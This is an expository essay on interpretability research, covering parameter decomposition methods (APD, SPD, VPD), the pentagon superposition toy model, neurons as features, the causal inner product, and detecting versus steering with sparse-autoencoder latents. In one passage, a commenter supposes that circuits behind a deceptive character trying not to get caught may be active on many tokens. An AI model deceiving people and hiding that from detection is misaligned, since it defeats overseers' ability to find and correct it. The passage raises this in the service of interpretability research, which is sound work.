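Suppose a subcomponent adds 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron whose offset is −5. If nothing else reaches the neuron, its activation is 0 with or without the subcomponent. If other subcomponents add 4, its activation is 1 with the subcomponent and 0 without it. The subcomponent responds equally strongly in both cases, but removing it can change the network's output only in the second.

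If a feature is a property of the input that activates a mechanism, then which features a network has depends on what "active" means. If it means that the mechanism responds, a feature resembles a dictionary latent and covers every input whose activations overlap with $v_c$, including many unrelated inputs that overlap slightly because of superposition. If it means that the mechanism is needed for the network's output, the feature also depends on later layers and on the rest of the input. Braun and colleagues intended this second, causal meaning, under which a cat subcomponent is inactive on a photograph of a cat if the network would produce the same output without it, however strongly it responds.

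The causal meaning is hard to apply when a network has backups. Suppose either of two subcomponents can do a job alone. Ablating them one at a time changes nothing, which suggests that neither defines a feature. Ablating both changes the output, so the masking rule requires at least one to have some importance, and the minimality loss favours listing only one. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, warn that a decomposition could lose redundant mechanisms this way, and that nobody has yet addressed the problem for decompositions of whole models.

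### Eight circuits in one matrix

Restricting subcomponents to rank one keeps them simple, but one of them may still contain several mechanisms. If eight circuits read from different directions $v_1, \dots, v_8$ and write to the same direction $u$, their sum is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} u v_i^{T} = u\,(v_1 + \dots + v_8)^{T},$$

which again has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical network that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide and uses one circuit at a time. Groups of eight circuits share their source or target neurons, so a decomposition could merge each group into one subcomponent without increasing the minimality loss. The researchers saw signs of this in practice too. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when $v_c \cdot h$ was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

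VPD's extra penalty on frequently needed subcomponents is a response to this problem. If $s_c$ is the sum of $|g_c|^p$ over the $N$ tokens in a batch, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c).$$

With eight tokens and importances of either 0 or 1, the penalty for a subcomponent that the network needs on four tokens is $4\log_2 5 / 8 \approx 1.16$. If it is split into two subcomponents, each needed on two tokens, the total penalty is $2 \times 2\log_2 3 / 8 \approx 0.79$. The researchers arrived at this formula largely by trial. Their theoretical reason for it is that a frequently used subcomponent has to be stored more precisely and so takes longer to describe.

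Rank and frequency measure simplicity only indirectly. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps. They concede that a short description of the weights is "merely a proxy measure" for this, that they have no reason to think their penalties are the best choice, and that they lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is. For instance, a subcomponent that writes to one neuron and one that writes to a thousand both have rank one, although a thousand neurons can compute far more from their input.

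Some mechanisms, such as the rotation of the clock hand, need more than one subcomponent. VPD includes a procedure for clustering subcomponents, but it compares importances only at the same token, so it misses circuits whose parts work on different tokens. The researchers rarely used it, because most subcomponents were interpretable without it. They therefore mostly interpreted pieces of single matrices, each of which may be only part of a mechanism in Braun and colleagues' original sense.

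### VPD on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on a general collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these had an average importance above one in a million at the end of training. On average, a token needed 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those 9,972.

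They then measured how well the model predicted text with various subcomponents removed. For each loss, the final column gives the share of the original training that the model had needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
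| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Late in training, even a small improvement in loss takes a great deal of computing, so the small differences between these losses represent a lot of training. With only the subcomponents whose importance is above zero, the model predicts about as well as it would after an eighth of its training. VPD's result compares well with that of the sparse autoencoder that replaced the activations of only one layer of GPT-4, which then predicted only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. But the supposedly unneeded subcomponents clearly contribute something, since the model predicts better with random amounts of them than with none.

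The adversary did more damage. KL divergence measures how far one set of predictions departs from another, and is zero if they are identical. The average divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a value of at most 11, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents makes the model confidently wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable. Until someone achieves it, an importance of zero means that a subcomponent can be removed in most combinations, which is weaker than the definition requires.

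Robustness matters even more because the network that predicts the importances is so large. Going by the dimensions in the paper, it has roughly half a billion parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to describe. Only the masking prevents a network of that size from performing much of the model's computation itself by choosing which subcomponents to switch on and off, as in the circle of arrows.

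The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders. When they trained each method in its usual way, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods on the same objective, although VPD was less prone to overfitting its training objective. To test interpretability, they showed a language model several inputs on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

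A commenter on the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues questioned the reliance on sparsity, because the circuits that most need interpreting, such as those behind a deceptive character trying not to get caught, might be in use on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find mechanisms in nearly constant use, and had found one that attends to the previous token. Several circuits in one layer would count as one mechanism if the network used all of them on every token, and the researcher conceded that VPD would struggle to separate them.

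### Tests on other models

Before VPD, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to a larger model, GPT-2 small, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They used only two sentences, about which sports Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the few that were active only on one athlete's name sharply reduced the probability of the right sport for that athlete and had little effect on other facts.

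Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that the activations on two sentences cover only a small part of the space, which leaves the subcomponents arbitrary in every other direction. When they decomposed a 12-layer model using only "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", removing any of the subcomponents badly disrupted the model on other text. Their alternative adds ordinary text to the training data and assigns everything the two prompts do not need to one catch-all component. They could then erase either completion with almost no side effects. When they swapped the directions that two pairs of subcomponents write to, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The subcomponents had not been trained for this swap, so its success is good evidence that they read and write what the decomposition implies.

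If a decomposition finds a network's own parts, separate runs should find the same ones. On the two prompts, runs from different random starting points largely agreed. Decompositions of the whole four-layer model agreed less. Vigouroux and Sharkey cite an average cosine similarity between each subcomponent and its closest match in another run of 0.48 for the directions written to and 0.51 for those read from, where 1 would mean identical directions. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because a rank-two mechanism, like the identity matrix above, can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and two runs could split the same mechanism differently. Without reliable clustering, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement this explains.

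Groups that did not develop VPD have had less success with it. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried it on single matrices of larger models. With its original objective, VPD did not reproduce the models' behaviour closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they used a variant trained to reproduce the matrix's output. Their own method approximates each matrix as a product of two matrices with few nonzero entries. It matched the accuracy of the other methods with less than 1% of the data they used, and usually needed fewer connections to account for a task. It also defines simplicity differently from VPD, because its units have few connections but don't have to be inactive on most inputs, so a researcher who adopted it would divide the same weights into different mechanisms.

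In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the intruder test to one matrix from each of three models. Chance is 0.20, and VPD's subcomponents scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. Ignoring small importances did not help on the two larger models. Removing the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature was usually no more precise than removing random ones. These results count against VPD as a general tool, but less decisively against the definition behind it, because VPD has several settings that need careful tuning and Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed all the matrices of one small model together rather than one matrix alone.

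Cao and colleagues conclude that weights alone do not determine a decomposition, and that researchers should tie each component to a feature in the activations. Their method trains a dictionary and a set of rank-one components together, and switches on each component exactly when the latent with the same number is active. The components scored between 0.57 and 0.68 on the intruder test. The method drops the requirements that components add up to the weights and that unneeded ones be removable in any combination, because they found that these requirements had mixed or harmful effects on their measures. The method may be the more practical tool, but it pairs each component with one feature from the start, so it cannot show whether features and mechanisms correspond.

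## Where a feature and a mechanism coincide

The pentagon network from *Toy Models of Superposition* is one of the simplest networks in which a feature and a mechanism coincide, and it is small enough to check by hand. The same arithmetic also shows for which inputs they do not coincide.

### The pentagon by hand

The network takes a list $x$ of five feature values and computes

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

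The matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns. Column $w_i$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. An input that contains features 1 and 3, each with value 1, becomes the hidden vector $w_1 + w_3$. Multiplying this vector by $W^T$ gives its dot product with each column.

With directions of length 1, a feature with value 1 produced an output of only 0.69. Longer directions correct this. Suppose the columns point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and every entry of $b$ is −0.447. Each column's squared length, which is its dot product with itself, is 1.447. Its dot product with either neighbour is $1.447\cos 72^\circ = 0.447$, and with each of the other two columns it is $1.447\cos 144^\circ = -1.171$.

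When only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the hidden vector is $w_1$, and its dot products with the five columns are 1.447, 0.447, −1.171, −1.171 and 0.447. Adding the offset gives 1, 0, −1.618, −1.618 and 0, and ReLU turns this into $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, which is exactly the input.

Replacing columns 2 to 5 with zeros leaves the hidden vector at $w_1$, because the input multiplied those columns by zero anyway. The first dot product is still 1.447. The other four are now 0, which the offset lowers to −0.447 and ReLU sets back to 0, so the output does not change. It also stays the same if a researcher shrinks the four columns by any mixture of amounts, since no dot product for features 2 to 5 can then exceed 0.447. The four columns therefore pass the strict test for unneeded parts, which requires that researchers can remove them in any combination without changing the output. Deleting column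 1 instead makes every output zero.

Column 1, $w_1$, is thus both the direction that stands for feature 1 in the hidden layer and the part of the weights that the network needs to process that feature. The network uses $w_1$ to write the feature into the hidden layer and then, through $W^T$, to read it out. Looking for features in the activations and looking for mechanisms in the weights would both lead to $w_1$.

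The match is less tidy when two features are present.

| Features present | Dot products with columns 1 to 5 | Output | Columns whose deletion changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.447, 0.447, −1.171, −1.171, 0.447 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.894, 1.894, −0.724, −2.342, −0.724 | (1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.276, 0.894, 0.276, −0.724, −0.724 | (0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 |

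When the input contains the neighbouring features 1 and 2, the output contains both at the wrong strength, and the network needs only columns 1 and 2, as expected. When the input contains features 1 and 3, the output contains only feature 2. Deleting column 2 leaves no output, so the mechanism for feature 2 was acting although that feature was absent from the input.

The input multiplies column 2 by zero, so the column adds nothing to the hidden layer and has an effect only through its use in $W^T$. The hidden vector $w_1 + w_3$ equals $0.618\,w_2$, the same hidden vector that feature 2 alone would produce with a value of 0.618. Nothing after the hidden layer, including column 2 in $W^T$, can distinguish the two inputs.

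This is a problem for defining a feature as the property of the input that activates a mechanism. The property that activates column 2 is, roughly, "feature 2 is present, or features 1 and 3 are". Calling the output for features 1 and 3 an error assumes that column 2 is *for* feature 2, but the definition doesn't support this, because it counts everything that activates the mechanism. Training could justify the assumption, since it rewarded the network for recovering feature 2 and penalised it for the false output, but then what counts as the feature would depend on how the network was trained as well as on its weights.

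Feature 1 can also be present while its mechanism makes no difference. This happens when the feature is present alone with a value below about 0.309. At a value of 0.2, for example, its dot product is 0.289, which is less than the offset, so the output is zero with or without column 1.

### What the match depends on

The pentagon works because few features are present at once. Suppose each feature is present, with value 1, on 10% of inputs, independently of the others. Then about 9% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly two features that are not neighbours, and so produce a false output like the one above. If each feature is present on only 1% of inputs, that share falls to about 1%. The correspondence between columns and features therefore depends partly on the data. Someone who tested the same weights on inputs with many features present would often find columns in use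 when their features were absent.

The match between feature and mechanism also depends on the threshold. Elhage and colleagues describe interference as a drawback of superposition that "requires nonlinear filtering". Without ReLU, the pentagon's output for feature 1 alone is $(1, 0, -1.618, -1.618, 0)$, and deleting column 3 changes the third entry to −0.447. Every column then affects the output on every input that contains a feature, so no column belongs to one feature in particular.

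For each feature to match its own mechanism, the features must also sometimes occur separately. If features 1 and 2 always appeared together, APD's search for few, simple components would put both columns into one component, even though the network stores the features in different directions.

Elhage and colleagues suggested in the Transformer Circuits Thread that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser networks with the same features and no interference. For the pentagon, the larger network has five dimensions and five perpendicular columns, each of which matters exactly when its feature is present, whatever else the input contains. The pentagon behaves like that network only on inputs where interference stays below the threshold.

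### APD on the pentagon

Braun and colleagues took the columns of $W$ as the true mechanisms of this kind of network and tested whether APD could find them. For each feature, the target was a matrix with that feature's column in its original position and zeros everywhere else. These matrices have rank one and add up to $W$. Strictly, each mechanism also includes one entry of the offset $b$, but they treated all of $b$ as one component that is always active.

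Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each true column and the corresponding column of the component that matched it best. The average was 0.998 for five features in two dimensions and 0.996 for 40 features in ten. The recovered columns were 89% and 94% as long as the true ones. They suspect that interference causes this shortfall, because each component learns small amounts of the other mechanisms to reproduce the noise in the output.

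The evidence that APD separated the columns comes from the researchers' plots of the components for the five-feature network, where each component consists mainly of one column. The similarity scores alone are not enough, because a single component equal to the whole of $W$ would contain every column and also score a perfect 1.

Singular value decomposition, the usual way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, yields at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows. APD found five. Their columns are five directions in a two-dimensional hidden layer, the kind of set that a sparse autoencoder looks for in the activations, but Braun and colleagues found these features by decomposing only the weights. This is the clearest support in their experiments for a link between features and mechanisms.

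The researchers needed to know the mechanisms in advance to recover them with APD, though. On AXRP, Sharkey said the group had chosen the number of active components by searching for values that produced the known mechanisms. The five-feature case was also so brittle that they had to change how APD estimates the importance of components, and the change did not help elsewhere. When the total number of components was slightly wrong, APD sometimes missed features and sometimes failed altogether.

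### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

The pentagon stores features and returns them. Braun and colleagues also wanted a network that computes something, so they trained one to turn each of 100 inputs $x_i$ into $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ with only 50 ReLU neurons. The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower error, and each of its neurons contributed to several functions. The researchers called this compressed computation.

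APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. The researchers then removed half of the components at a time. In most cases the output hardly changed if they kept the components for the inputs that were present, but the error rose sharply if they removed those components. Some components also partly computed a second function, so removing them increased the error on inputs where they were supposed to be irrelevant. In a version with the neurons split between two layers, APD found components that spanned both, but more of them served two functions.

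The correspondence therefore seemed able to hold even when features greatly outnumber neurons, but it was unclear what the network computed. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the network's advantage to something unintended in its design, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. Stefan Heimersheim, one of the paper's authors, had also worked on APD.

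The network first places its 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, using a fixed matrix $E$, and finally reads the outputs back with $E^T$. A residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons. Random directions are not quite perpendicular, and in 1,000 dimensions their dot products are typically about 0.03 in size. The residual connection therefore delivers $E^T E x$ instead of $x$, and the neurons have to make up the difference:

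$$x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - E^T E x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - E^T E.$$

The matrix $M$ mixes a little of every input into every output, so the neurons had an additional, unintended task.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$ and reproduced the original results. When they set $M$ to zero, the network no longer did better on sparse inputs than the obvious solution, whose average error per feature is 0.0833. A network first trained with $M$ lost its advantage immediately when they continued training it without $M$. The error fell as they increased the size of the entries of $M$ to about 0.03, then rose with larger entries. The directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by $M$.

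The evidence that mixing produces the advantage is strong, because the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. Their account of how the neurons use the mixing is less complete, since weights constructed from $M$ alone beat the obvious solution but did not match the trained network.

APD's components still reproduce what the network does with each input, and removing them still has the effects that Braun and colleagues measured. But the researchers judged the components against 100 separate ReLU functions, and the network was probably doing something else, so the experiment is weak evidence that APD can find true mechanisms when neurons are shared. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats the dispute as a reason to check the mechanism whenever a network beats a baseline.

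A small change to the training does produce the intended kind of network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which eliminates $M$, and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. An error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another gives a total of 1 under either penalty. An error of 0.7 on both gives 0.98 with squares but only 0.48 with fourth powers. The new penalty therefore strongly favours handling all the features moderately well over handling half of them perfectly.

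The resulting network computed all 100 functions about equally well. The obvious solution's error was about 28 times as large on the fourth-power measure. Each feature used between five and seven neurons, and each neuron served between 10 and 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call a feature's set of neurons its codeword. When they placed the activations produced by one feature on the neurons of another feature's codeword, the strongest output was the second feature in every case they tried.

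The correspondence holds here at the level of codewords. A feature's mechanism consists of its connections into and out of the neurons in its codeword, and no single neuron could serve as the mechanism for any feature. As in the pentagon, the network reads a feature from nearly the same neurons it writes it to, and interference makes the outputs systematically too small, which limits how much a feature leaks into the outputs of absent ones. The researchers plan to test parameter decomposition on this network, now that they have a much better idea of what the right answer is.

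### Filan's objection

A drawback of testing on a network with a known answer is that somebody chose the answer. This was the root of Filan's complaint on AXRP that APD's main tests felt "very representation-y". The networks had to output each input feature, either unchanged or after a ReLU, so there was one task per feature and the ideal decomposition had one component per task. Such tests could not reveal a mechanism that represents nothing, or a feature that requires several mechanisms.

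Sharkey conceded the point. Earlier in the interview, he had explained that the ideal components were known because "we get to choose a lot about the data distribution". Choosing sparse, independent features and requiring the network to reproduce each one meets most of the conditions for a match between features and mechanisms before training begins.

The arithmetic of the pentagon still shows that a feature and a mechanism can coincide, and on which inputs they do. The group built one network by hand to compute a gated trigonometric function, which is closer to what Filan wanted, but Sharkey said that gradients did not work well on it. Sharkey also proposed putting a rotation between the pentagon's two steps, which would add a mechanism that every input needs.

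### Neurons in trained models

Nobody designs the neurons of a language model to match features, so they are a better place to look for ordinary cases. A neuron in an MLP layer resembles a column of the pentagon, except that it reads along one vector and writes along another. In the simplest version it adds

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x + b)\,u$$

to the residual stream. The input weights $v$ determine what the neuron recognises, and the output weights $u$ determine what it does in response. For instance, $v$ might match passages about cats, while $u$ makes the word "purred" more likely.

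When $v \cdot x + b$ is negative, the neuron adds nothing, so deleting it can affect the model only on inputs that activate it. If the affected inputs share one property, and later layers use the neuron's output, then the neuron is a mechanism and the property is its feature.

To meet this description, real neurons must first be off most of the time. Many current models use smoother functions than ReLU, so their neurons' activations are rarely exactly zero. But Tigges and colleagues, who could silence most neuron activations with little harm, also found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The model they tested sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has no such selection, and inneratom-ai found that 21.5% of its neurons had to stay on for each token to keep the damage equally small.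 Even in that model, most neurons can be silenced for any given token with little harm, though the line between on and off is less sharp than in the pentagon.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders. Researchers can therefore describe a computation in terms of a few active neurons, without using a learned dictionary.

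The other question is whether a neuron recognises one property. Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits that, besides the roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B with one main job, another 7% have two related jobs and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. A neuron can thus match a feature at every network size, but the features available to match depend on the size.

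These numbers depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The last step is a natural extension given the neuron's history, but a researcher who saw only the finished neuron would have to describe its feature as either of two kinds of text. Cammarata acknowledges that the share varies with the threshold for weak activations and with how one groups meanings, and offers it only as a rough guide.

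Sometimes a better description shows that a neuron that seemed to have several features has only one. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain. If so, the labels "cat" and "car" had obscured the neuron's single feature, and V shapes with neither a cat nor a car nearby should also activate it. The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. His view is too dismissive of the retraining result, but it is a fair warning about the audits, since an inventive observer can find something in common between most pairs of things.

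A stricter check is to test how well a written description predicts a neuron's activations. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe neurons, then gave the descriptions to a language model that had not seen the activations. The model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison. In their more important simulation test, the model used a description to estimate a neuron's activation on each token of passages where the neuron was strongly active. Substituting these estimates for the deleted neuron undid 73% of the repairable damage. For many neurons, then, a short statement of the feature can replace much of what the input weights compute. Tigges and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

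Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, tested their interpretations of what neurons add to the residual stream by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a single neuron often has an interpretable role even when it is only a small part of the mechanism for recalling a fact.

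A neuron chosen for one concept can be used separately to detect that concept and to steer a model's behaviour, as the duality would lead one to expect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the residual stream. As detectors, the neurons generally recognised harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

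The 1% figure measures what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so it does not show that neurons almost always have one feature. A neuron can add the same thing for unrelated reasons. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel passes this test because it adds one concept each time. But the two questions have little in common except their answer, and an automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

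## Recognising a property and acting on it

The neuron that adds "John" responds to one pattern and writes a different one. A network's processing of cats can be divided in the same way. Some weights turn evidence of fur, ears and whiskers into a pattern of activations that represents a cat. Other weights use that pattern to raise the score of the label "cat" or make the word "purred" more likely. Either group could be called "the cat mechanism".

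Defining a feature as a property that activates a mechanism doesn't single out one of these parts, because each of them then has a feature. The weights that promote "purred" matter only where a verb could come next, so their feature is narrower than "cat". The weights that recognise cats matter wherever removing them would disturb at least one later use of the pattern. If the network uses the pattern in many ways, their feature is close to "cat". If it uses the pattern only to promote "purred", the two sets of weights have almost the same feature, although they do different jobs.

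### Vectors and the functions that read them

Reading and writing are related by an exact mathematical duality, different from the one Sharkey had in mind. A direction that a network writes is a vector that it adds to its activations. A direction that it reads is a linear function that takes the activations $h$ and returns the number $v \cdot h$. The linear functions on an $n$-dimensional space form another $n$-dimensional space, called the dual space. The definitions of the two spaces don't determine which function corresponds to which vector.

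Pairing them requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number:

$$\langle a, b \rangle = a^T M b.$$

Here $M$ is a symmetric matrix for which $\langle a, a \rangle$ is positive unless $a$ is zero. The vector $u$ corresponds to the function "take the inner product with $u$", which reads along $Mu$. The ordinary dot product uses the identity matrix for $M$, so it pairs every vector with itself, which makes the choice of $M$ easy to overlook.

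The choice matters even in two dimensions. Suppose a network writes "cat" along $(1, 0)$ and "dog" along $(0.8, 0.6)$. If a later layer detects cats by reading along $(1, 0)$, it gets 1 for a cat and 0.8 for a dog. Reading along $v = (1, -1.33)$ instead gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. The best direction for detecting cats is therefore 53 degrees away from the direction in which the network writes them.

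The detector is also a poor direction for writing to the activations. Adding $v$ contributes 2.78 units of cat but also removes 2.22 units of dog. A researcher who found $v$ by training a cat detector, and then added it to make the network represent cats, would also suppress its representation of dogs.

One inner product does pair the two cat directions. If the amounts of cat and dog vary independently, each with variance 1, the covariance matrix of the activations and its inverse are

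$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.33 \\ -1.33 & 4.56 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $M = C^{-1}$, the writing direction for cat, $(1, 0)$, corresponds to the detector $(1, -1.33)$, and cat and dog are perpendicular. In coordinates that list the amounts of cat and dog, the writing direction and the detector for cat both become $(1, 0)$.

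### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out this duality for the last step of a language model. By then the model has condensed the text $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$. It also has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ that might come next, and it computes

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)).$$

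Park and colleagues define a concept such as male⇒female by pairs of words, for example "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If the model represents the concept linearly, the differences $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ both point along one vector, $\gamma_W$. From the formula for the probabilities,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big),$$

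so $\gamma_W$ is a detector. Its dot product with $\lambda(x)$ measures how strongly the text favours the female word.

The right vector to add to $\lambda(x)$ to change the prediction, $\lambda_W$, generally differs from $\gamma_W$. Park and colleagues define $\lambda_W$ using pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", which differ in the target concept but not in any concept that can vary independently of it. Language can vary independently of gender, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. They prove that $\lambda_W \cdot \gamma_W$ is positive and that $\lambda_W \cdot \gamma_Z$ is zero for every such independent concept $Z$. Adding $\lambda_W$ therefore makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making French more likely relative to English. The cat detector met the same conditions with respect to dogs.

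Training does not determine the inner product. Replacing every $\gamma(y)$ by $A\gamma(y)$ and every $\lambda(x)$ by $A^{-T}\lambda(x)$, for any invertible matrix $A$, keeps all the model's predictions the same but can change the angles between concepts. Park and colleagues therefore add the requirement that independent concepts be perpendicular. They call an inner product that meets this requirement a causal inner product, and prove that it converts each detector $\gamma_W$ into the matching $\lambda_W$, provided there are enough independent concepts to span the space.

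To estimate such an inner product, they assume that the gender of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals little about its language, and likewise for other independent concepts. This leads to

$$\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma_W,$$

the same inverse covariance as in the example of the cat and the dog. The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension, and they set all of these to 1 without a principle for doing so.

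They tested the theory on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For every concept except thing⇒part, the differences between word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The French⇒Spanish detector, built from single words, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text. When they added the male⇒female vector $\lambda_W$ to the model's vector for "Long live the", "queen" rose to first place and "king" eventually fell out of the top five, while the preference between "king" and "King" did not change. This is strong evidence for the conversion, because they derived a working intervention from a detector without using any examples of interventions.

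They also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under their inner product. This is less impressive, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques this work and its sequel, reports that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Park and colleagues also leave aside the model's weights and the activations of its intermediate layers. Their result connects detecting a concept at the output with changing it there, but does not connect a feature with the computation that produced it.

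The freedom to choose $A$ affects what "linear representation" can mean. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. If two models related by $A$ count as the same, then saying that two concepts are 60 degrees apart does not yet describe the model, because $A$ can change the angle.

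### Components in the backward pass

Inside the network, a rank-one component has one direction of each kind, since it reads from $v$ and writes to $u$. Braun and colleagues remark that these roles swap in the backward pass, in which a training program works from the output towards the input to compute gradients. If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to what the component writes, the gradient it passes back is

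$$(u v^T)^T g = (u \cdot g)\,v.$$

The component now reads from $u$ and writes to $v$. This is the same duality, because a gradient is a linear function that maps a small change in the activations to the change in the output.

The component's estimated effect on the output is the product $(v \cdot x)(u \cdot g)$. The factor $v \cdot x$ depends on what the input contains, while $u \cdot g$ depends on what later layers do with the result. If either is zero, the component makes no difference. Braun and colleagues expect learned components to ignore any direction that has no activations or no later effects.

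A parameter component therefore belongs to both recognition and action, because it links something the network has already represented to something it can still use. In the five-feature example, a single column could stand for both because the network wrote with $W$ and read with its transpose, a constraint that most layers do not have.

### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Once researchers have named a latent after the inputs that activate it, they may steer the model by amplifying that latent to push the model's text towards the named concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested how often the inputs that activate a latent match its effect on the text. They sampled 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, 6,800 in all.

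For each latent they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder column would promote most if the model turned that column directly into a prediction. Researchers call this shortcut the logit lens. The latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on the list. To get its output score, they amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured the change in

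$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the best-placed token on the list and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. This pattern was reversed in the last third, and latents in the layers between scored low on both. Few latents scored high on both.

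One latent in layer 8 of the smaller model is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but an output score of 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over. The latent promotes what usually follows "primary" rather than the word itself. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. Even some latents with high input and output scores promoted what follows the word they detect, such as one for "contact" that filled the text with "lenses" when amplified.

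A latent can respond to a clear property and still have an input score of zero, because the score compares the tokens that activate the latent with the tokens it promotes. For example, a latent that became active on "she combed her" and promoted "hair" would score zero. The scores show that the property a latent responds to and the word it promotes are rarely the same.

The distinction matters when choosing latents for steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random subsets of the same size gave no significant improvement. Some of this gain is expected, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

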